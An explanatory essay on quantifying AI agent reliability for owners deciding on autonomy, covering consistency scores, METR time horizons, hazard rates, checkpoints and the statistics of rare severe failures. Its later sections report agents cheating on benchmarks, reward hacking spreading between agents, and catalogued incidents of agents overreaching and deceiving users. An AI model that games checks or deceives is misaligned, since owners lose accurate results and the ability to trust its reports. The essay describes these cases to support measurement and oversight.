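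The most serious problem with a gate based on all-of-5 success is that it can strongly favour one of two agents that fail equally often. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 80%, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 33%. If both agents receive every task, both fail 20% of the time, and they do the same total harm if every failure is equally harmful. The consistent agent may even be worse for some users, because a customer whose request is one it always fails can't get help by trying again.

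The consistent agent is safer only if its owner can recognise the failing tasks and send them to a person. These tasks are easy to spot in testing. An agent with a success probability of 0.8 on every task would fail five times out of five on only about one task in 3,000, so a task with five failures is almost certainly one that the consistent agent always fails. Spotting such tasks among new requests is harder. If a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly diverts none of the others, the agent still handles 82 of every 100 requests and fails on two, a failure rate of 2.4%. This is nearly twice the 1.25% maximum under the break-even rule for a $500 failure and a $5 review.

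Sometimes no filter can identify the failing tasks in advance. DMAIC-Bench contains pairs of tasks with the same instructions but different data, so that the agent should continue in one and stop or take a different route in the other. Agents took the right path in 92% of the cases where they should continue but only 19% of the others. An owner could not tell the two apart from the instructions, because the difference appears only after the agent has analysed the data. Many of the agents computed the relevant check correctly and carried on anyway. In such cases, adding a software rule that blocks the next step when the check fails would be better than trying to sort the requests.

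Repeated runs can also guide decisions about upgrades, but a single all-of-k score can hide regressions. If a new version becomes fully consistent on 30 tasks and stops being fully consistent on 30 others, its score stays the same, but an owner who let the old version work alone on the second group can no longer rely on the new one for those tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore count the tasks that move in each direction and apply McNemar's test. If b tasks improve and c get worse, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 improvements and 10 regressions, the statistic is 10, which is good evidence of a real gain. The 10 regressions still need attention before the new version takes over those tasks.

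### Choosing k from the time between checks

The best way to avoid an arbitrary k is to set it to the number of times the agent will do the job before somebody checks the results. If an agent makes a backup every night and a technician inspects the backups once a week, k is 7. All-of-7 success is then the chance that the technician finds nothing wrong, which matters to the owner.

Suppose the owner wants that chance to be at least 95%. The success probability for one backup must then be at least 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%. Other schedules give other requirements:

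| Check | Uses between checks | Success needed per use for a 95% chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| After every use | 1 | 95% |
| Weekly | 7 | 99.3% |
| Monthly | 30 | 99.8% |

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the number of runs an agent can do at a given success probability. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can do the job five times before the chance of at least one failure exceeds 5%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time can do it 51 times. An owner who cannot make the agent more reliable can therefore limit the risk by checking its work more often.

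This way of choosing k makes most sense when a failure keeps doing damage until someone finds it. A missed backup is harmless until a disk fails, when it becomes disastrous, and a wrong price on a website costs money on every sale. If each failure does a fixed amount of harm at once, the length of the interval does not change the average harm per use, so average success remains the better guide.

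Large values of k are hard to test directly because all-of-30, for example, needs at least 30 runs on every task and preferably many more. This is manageable for a single repeated job, since all the runs can go to that job. An owner with a large set of tasks may have to settle for all-of-5 and shorten the interval between checks to match.

### Outcome consistency

All-of-k mixes two things, how often an agent succeeds and how repeatable its results are. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure repeatability alone. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of which was a set of τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. For each task they computed

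outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the observed success rate, and they averaged the results over the tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so one success scores the same as four, and none scores the same as five.

Outcome consistency measures how often two runs of the same task agree. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half, so the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The agent with a success probability of 0.8 on every task has a consistency of 0.36, and the agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of tasks and never on the rest has a consistency of 1. All-of-2 success equals the average minus a quarter of (1 − consistency), which is 64% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

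An earlier version of the paper used a different formula, which four readers independently reported as wrong. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it divided the sample variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1. The usual sample variance includes a correction factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, so for pass-or-fail results the ratio was always K/(K − 1) unless every run had the same result. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 and the score was −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so a task with four successes scored the same as a task with three.

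The final 2026 version removes the correction factor and divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have, which produces the smooth scale. Removing the correction factor alone would have made the ratio exactly 1, so every mixed task would still have scored zero. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, so it is stricter than the new one. Anyone comparing consistency scores from different dates should check which formula they use.

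The new score tends to be too high when there are few runs. For a task with true success probability p, tested with K runs, it is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. A task with a success probability of 0.5 should score 0, for example, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Princeton accepts this bias because the measure is meant to describe the runs that took place, not to estimate the agent's underlying probability of success. As a result, an agent tested with three runs will tend to look more consistent than the same agent tested with ten.

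An agent that always fails scores 1 on outcome consistency, because its results never vary. Separating consistency from ability can be useful, since a predictable failure is easier to plan around than a random one, but it makes the score misleading on its own. On Princeton's leaderboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy has only 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail the hard tasks every time. An owner who sets a minimum for outcome consistency therefore also needs one for average success, or an agent that always fails will pass.

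## Predicting success on long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps to move a customer database to a new system, and one bad step can spoil the result. The simplest way to predict the chance of success is to multiply the success probabilities of the steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or 37%. Raising that probability to 99% requires each step to succeed with probability 0.99^(1/100), or 99.99%, which means making a hundredth as many errors.

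This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that each has the same independent chance of failing, and that the agent never repairs an error. The last assumption matters most. If the agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Success rises to 90% if the agent repairs 90% of its errors, and to 99% if it repairs 99%. An agent can therefore become reliable on long tasks by repairing its errors as well as by making fewer.

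Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain part of the progress on long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read the records of failed runs by two older OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it still failed were harder.

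The calculation also goes wrong when failure rates differ between tasks. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of steps on half of its tasks and 1.9% on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the agent completes 100 steps on 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones. Its overall success rate is therefore 53%, not the 37% calculated from the average. The same inequality makes all-of-k success higher than the average success rate raised to the power k.

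### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count because two agents may divide the same job differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then made about eight runs per task, and the researchers fitted a curve of the form

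p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the predicted success rate, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, or a log-logistic curve in time itself. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

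At an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. For example, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about 20 to 30 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on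 the rest.

METR's scale uses the times of skilled people who are new to the project, so an owner placing a job on it needs to estimate how long such a person would take. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers did, and agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. A job that takes an experienced employee one hour may therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. Agents also did worse on messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidy tasks of the same length.

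METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. If the grader wrongly fails correct work on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

### Current horizons

By early 2026, the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to measure the agents' limits. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

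Estimates at this level depend heavily on seemingly minor choices. Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR, found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Barry also tried counting every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only raise the agent's measured success rate, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

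METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. This is presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

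The 40-hour figure is rough, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Barry compared earlier estimates with people's actual times and concluded that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out, but a consistent bias would not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the same error affects old and new models alike.

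Progress also seems uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

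Calculating the horizon for a higher success rate from the 50% horizon requires knowing how the risk of failure accumulates during a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, each additional minute of human time carries the same risk, as in the simple calculation with steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate explains the results of Kwa and colleagues. Success then falls exponentially with length, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate p is

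h × ln(p) / ln(0.5),

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, 15 minutes against 59. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. By eye, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's and needed one parameter instead of two.

Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate as well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from combining results from people with different abilities.

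Later analyses pointed to a falling hazard rate for agents too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a January 2026 post in which Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ) to METR's data. Here s sets the scale, and the shape κ shows how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls when κ is below 1, stays constant when κ is 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February, Ord accepted this result and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

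Zhao objects that a horizon curve compares different tasks, so it cannot show what happens within any one of them. For example, the agent that fails 0.1% of steps on half of its tasks and 1.9% on the others has a constant hazard rate on every task. Its average chance of failing on the next step is 1% at the start but only 0.35% after 100 steps, because most of the surviving runs are then on the easier tasks. The drop comes entirely from this change in the mix of tasks, but someone who looked only at the combined results would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

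Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The same curve could equally come from tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

### What repeated runs can add

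Repeating each task gives some of the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that two independent one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run succeeds, because the agent is exposed to the same total risk. Zhao shows that the curve for two successes out of two is the ordinary curve with all task lengths divided by 2^(1/k), where k plays the same role as Hamilton's shape parameter but within a single task. A factor of 2 means the hazard is constant, a larger factor means it falls, and a smaller factor means it rises.

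Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. The factor was not clearly above 2 for any model, so the records give no good evidence that the hazard falls within a task. It was clearly below 2 for each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to avoid faults that affect a whole batch. In the newer data, the typical factor for the ten strongest models was about 1.4. Both results suggest that the hazard rises as a task goes on, as it would if early errors made later ones more likely.

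These conclusions depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot test: that runs of the same task are independent, that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty apart from length, that the ordinary curve is log-logistic, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the factor can fall below 2 without the hazard rising during any of them. The conclusions also depend on the choice of human times. When Zhao used only those tasks in the newer data that METR had timed people doing, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

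The factor will also be small if human time poorly predicts how difficult agents find a task. Some one-hour tasks may be easy for an agent and others impossible, so that its runs on the same task nearly always have the same result. Zhao cites a finding that all runs had the same result for 83% of METR's model-task pairs. About 60% would be expected if runs were independent and human time predicted difficulty well. The falling hazard therefore looks doubtful, but a rising hazard has not been established either.

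Whatever its cause, the agreement between runs means that requiring repeated success shortens an agent's time horizon less than a simple model predicts. In an October 2026 preprint that Zhao discusses, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore have an even chance of four successes on tasks of just under 7 hours. The simple model, which assumes a constant hazard rate and tasks of equal difficulty per minute, predicts 4 hours. At the estimated length, the agent would still fail at least one of the four runs half the time.

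### Varying the length of the same task

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to give an agent shorter and longer versions of the same task. Akshit Sinha and colleagues did something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total of the corresponding numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn was equally hard, so any decline in performance had to come from the length of the task.

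Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and larger models completed more turns even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Making the model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering mostly did. This is evidence that errors can cause further errors, which the simple calculation leaves out. But the task was artificial and most current agents reason before they act, so the result does not show that their hazard rate rises on ordinary work.

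An owner can run a similar test on a real job. Suppose an agent matches 10 invoices to payments without a mistake in 90% of runs. With a constant hazard rate, it should get through 20 invoices in 81% of runs and 40 in 66%. If it gets through 40 in only half of its runs, early mistakes are probably causing later ones, or the growing record is making it less accurate. If it gets through 40 in 80% of runs, it is probably repairing some of its mistakes. The longer batches should begin with the same invoices as the shorter ones, and the later invoices should be no harder. The owner should also repeat each batch many times and compare it with its longer version, because combining easy and hard batches would again make the hazard appear to fall.

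### Extrapolating to 99%

Most owners will have a published 50% horizon and no such test. It is tempting to calculate the 99% horizon from it. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two kinds of curve give these results:

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
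| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds | 10 seconds |

For example, with a 50% horizon of 960 minutes, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of 960 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 14 minutes. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 gives 960 × (1/99)^1.25, or 3 minutes. The two curves agree at 50% and differ by less than a factor of two at 80%, but by more than a factor of four at 99%. If the log-logistic slope were 0.6, the 99% horizon would be 27 seconds.

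The log-logistic curve, usually associated with a falling hazard, gives the shorter 99% horizon because a falling hazard means that more of the failures come early. If two agents both succeed half the time at 16 hours, the one whose risk starts high and then falls is worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. At 32 hours, the constant hazard rate predicts 25% success and the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 predicts 36%.

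Better statistics probably would not settle whether the 99% horizon is 3 or 14 minutes. Barry compared several families of curve, and many were about equally good at predicting tasks left out of the fit. Human time is also not a good measure of difficulty for tasks this short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the data to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent succeeds on 98.9% of tasks throughout that range, its 99% horizon is below 2 minutes, but if it succeeds on 99.1%, its horizon may be above 30. A difference of 0.2 percentage points, far too small to detect with METR's tasks, could therefore change the horizon more than fifteenfold.

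An agent may have no 99% horizon, because it may fail more than 1% of even the shortest tasks. People fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts, according to research that Barry mentions, and one of his alternative curves similarly caps agents' success rate at 99.5%. With that cap and a slope of 0.8, the 99% horizon in the example falls from 3 minutes to 1.3 minutes.

How much the choice of curve affects a decision about autonomy depends on the tolerable failure rate. In the earlier example, where a $5 review catches 80% of failures, the failure rate limit was 31% for a $20 failure. An agent with a 16-hour horizon stays within that limit on tasks of up to 6 hours under the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, or 8.7 hours under the constant hazard rate. These estimates are close enough to be useful because METR has many results near that success rate. For a $500 failure,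 the limit was 1.25%, and the corresponding lengths of 4 and 17 minutes are guesses. Longer tasks also change the inputs, since reviewing six hours of work costs more than $5 and a failure usually costs more than $20.

A 50% horizon of 16 hours justifies trying an agent on software tasks of that length if a person reviews the result before it takes effect. It is also a good reason not to let the agent do those tasks alone, unless failing about half the time is acceptable. If the work requires 99% reliability, the horizon does not justify unsupervised use at any task length, even three minutes. To justify that, the owner needs results from the actual job, run at its full length.

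Waiting for better models may help sooner than this suggests. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If that is right and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant hazard rate, or about 30 months after, assuming a slope of 0.8. This forecast uses the same extrapolated ratios as the table, so it is useful for planning but not for granting autonomy in advance.

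### Checkpoints and verified sub-steps

An owner who cannot wait can add checkpoints to the task, where a checker examines the work so far and the agent can return to the last accepted state. Without checks, an agent with 99% success per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If the task is divided into ten stages of ten steps, the agent completes each stage correctly with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If a perfect checker examines each stage and the agent may try it up to three times, a stage fails only when all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.0956^3, or 0.09%. The agent then completes all ten stages 99.1% of the time.

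Allowing three attempts at the whole task, with a perfect check at the end, would raise success only to 74.5%. It would also take about 200 steps on average, compared with about 110 when the agent repeats single stages. Checking early saves work because an error means redoing at most one stage.

The next table adds the imperfect checker from the earlier example on retries, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and assumes that it performs equally well on a stage and on the whole task:

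| Arrangement | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| Imperfect check at the end, up to three attempts at the task | 67.3% | 12.3% | 20.4% |
| Imperfect check after every stage, up to three attempts at each | 87.5% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Perfect check after every stage, up to three attempts at each | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |

Checking every stage with the imperfect checker greatly increases the share of right results but hardly reduces the share of wrong ones. About 1.1% of accepted stages are wrong, so over ten stages, one task in ten ends with a wrong result. Improving the checker reduces wrong results far more. If it accepted only 1% of wrong stages, 96.2% of tasks would end with a right result and 1.1% with a wrong one, just within the 1.25% limit for a $500 failure.

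The checkpoints must also catch the errors that matter. Two pieces of software can each pass their tests and still fail when run together, so a task with checked stages usually needs a check of the whole as well. Errors that pass a checkpoint may also mislead the agent later, as the planted errors did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The calculation leaves out this effect. As with retries, the agent should send messages and make payments only after the last check.

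Some long tasks have no natural stopping points. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand. Work that divides easily into verifiable parts, such as processing a thousand insurance claims, is therefore a better candidate for autonomy than its total length suggests. The owner can test the agent many times on single claims, because each run is short, and use a checkpoint between claims to keep an error in one from affecting the next.

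## Bounding rare, severe failures

An agent that fails more often can still do less damage. Suppose agent A fails in 5% of its runs: 4.9% of runs cost $10 each and 0.1% cost $100,000. Agent B fails in 10.01% of its runs: 10% cost $10 and 0.01% cost $100,000. Their expected losses per task are

A: 0.049 × $10 + 0.001 × $100,000 = $100.49

B: 0.1 × $10 + 0.0001 × $100,000 = $11.00

A has the higher average success, and if all tasks are equally hard, it also has higher best-of-k and all-of-k success for every k. But A costs nine times as much to use as B, and B is the better choice whenever a severe failure costs more than about $570.

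An ordinary test would probably not reveal this. If each agent makes 500 runs, there is a 58% chance that neither has a severe failure. In that case, the tester sees only the $10 failures, which cost about $0.50 per task for A and $1 for B, so A looks better on both cost and success.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

Three measures deal with the tail, meaning the rare, very costly end of the range of outcomes.

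| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 95% | 89.99% |
| Expected loss per task | $100.49 | $11.00 |
| Severe-failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average loss when the agent fails | $2,010 | $110 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | $10,009 | $1,010 |

Measuring the severe-failure rate requires a threshold of harm and enough runs for severe failures to show up. The rate doesn't measure how far a failure exceeds the threshold, so a $100,000 loss and a $10 million loss count the same if both are above it.

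The next measure is severity given a violation. Rabanser and colleagues define a violation as breaking a set constraint, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and average the severity over only the tasks that contain one. If every failure counts as a violation, this is the average loss per failure. Used alone, this average can mislead, because if agent A stopped making $10 mistakes, it would rise from $2,010 to $100,000 even though the agent had improved. Multiplying it by the violation rate gives the expected loss, which avoids this problem.

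Expected shortfall is the finance term for the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. A's worst 1% consists of all its $100,000 failures and some $10 failures, so the average is (0.1% × $100,000 + 0.9% × $10) / 1%, or $10,009. This measure needs many runs and a cost for each one. The worst 1% of 500 runs is five runs, and if none of them is a severe failure, the average loss is $10 for both agents. The choice of 1% is also arbitrary. Over the worst 0.1% of runs, the average loss is $100,000 for A and $10,009 for B.

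A company that can absorb any single failure can rely on expected loss alone. A small shop that would not survive a $100,000 loss should consider how likely it is to have one. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such loss is 63% with A and 9.5% with B.

### How severity grading goes wrong

Most graders rate severity on a short scale, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and compute a safety score of 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight. If a grader gives every $10 failure the lowest weight and every $100,000 failure the highest, agent A scores 0.987 and agent B 0.975, even though A is more dangerous. The highest weight is only four times the lowest, but the severe failure costs 10,000 times as much as the minor one. The ranking would be correct if the $10 failures broke no constraint, because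 only the severe ones would then count. An owner can avoid the problem by using estimated costs as the weights.

The grader is often another language model. In Princeton's *Methodology*, a model checks the record of each run for breaches of four default constraints, one of which forbids irreversible harmful actions. Even a small error rate matters a great deal when failures are rare. Agent B has about one severe failure in 10,000 runs, so a grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would add about ten false alarms. People can read eleven flagged runs and discard the false alarms, but they will not read the other 9,989 to find failures the grader missed.

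Missed cases may be the larger problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs, and a later study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs individually and found it in 37.1% of the successful runs made without any instruction against cheating. The audits covered different models, and NIST counted all logs instead of only successful runs, so differences in how the runs were checked don't explain the whole gap. Still, a low reported rate may only reflect a less thorough search. CAISI, part of NIST, had people confirm each case of cheating it reported, but warns that its detection tool may have missed others.

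*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds ways to cheat into its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. An owner can test for severe failures in a similar way. For example, the test database could contain decoy customers whom no task mentions, and a program could check after each run whether their records had changed or left the system. This method catches only the failures that someone anticipated.

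A grader must also score an action by the harm it would have done in real use, since deleting a table in a test environment harms nobody. Concealment increases that harm because the damage continues for longer before anyone notices. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a METR catalogue of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, scores overreach and deception separately and reports elements of both in 25 cases.

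### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose an agent's severe-failure rate is q and its runs are independent. It gets through n runs without a severe failure with probability (1 − q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the tester needs enough clean runs to make this probability 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is −2.996. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

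| Severe-failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no severe failure | Runs needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

If a $5 review catches 80% of failures, the break-even rule allows one $50,000 failure in 8,000 tasks. Showing that an agent meets this limit takes about 24,000 runs without such a failure, far more than one agent completes in any benchmark.

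To pass such a test reliably, an agent needs a severe-failure rate far below the 1% limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% gets through 299 runs without a severe failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a rate of about 0.035%, less than a twenty-fifth of the limit.

The owner should fix the number of runs, and the number of failures allowed, before the test begins. One severe failure in 299 runs raises the upper confidence limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the owner would have passed the agent after 299 clean runs, but responds to one failure by extending the test to 473 runs and allowing no more failures, the agent gets two chances to pass. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

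Once an agent has been repaired after a failure, its earlier runs no longer count as evidence of its reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see a long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence in the repaired software. For an agent, the count of failure-free runs must also restart whenever its instructions or model version change.

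### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. Suppose an agent does severe damage on every task of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up one task in 1,000, so the agent's severe-failure rate is 0.1%. A test of 3,000 different tasks chosen at random would have only a 5% chance of including none of that kind. A test of 100 tasks with 30 runs each also has 3,000 runs, but it would have a 90% chance of including none. If severe failures depend entirely on the task, 3,000 clean runs from the second test provide only as much evidence as 100 clean runs on different tasks, which is enough to rule out a rate above about 3%.

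Testing each agent alone could miss failures that are common when agents share a record of their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they would copy each other's cheating, which meant passing an automatic check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

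The test tasks must also resemble the real ones, because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without changing the meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 28% chance with the worst of the 25 alternatives. A tester who saw no failures in a million runs of the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk from that alternative. This is an extreme case, but rewording often changed the probability by a factor of 100 or more.

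### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation reached the limits of this method decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the requirement would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure.

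Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion without using confidence limits. They ask what someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is only an even chance of another 1,000. The same formula works for runs. An agent with 3,000 clean runs probably has a severe-failure rate below 0.1%, but its chance of completing the next 30,000 runs without a severe failure is 3,000/33,000, or about 9%.

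*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, makes a similar argument. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, even with 10,000 copies running at once. Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In debugging data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long.

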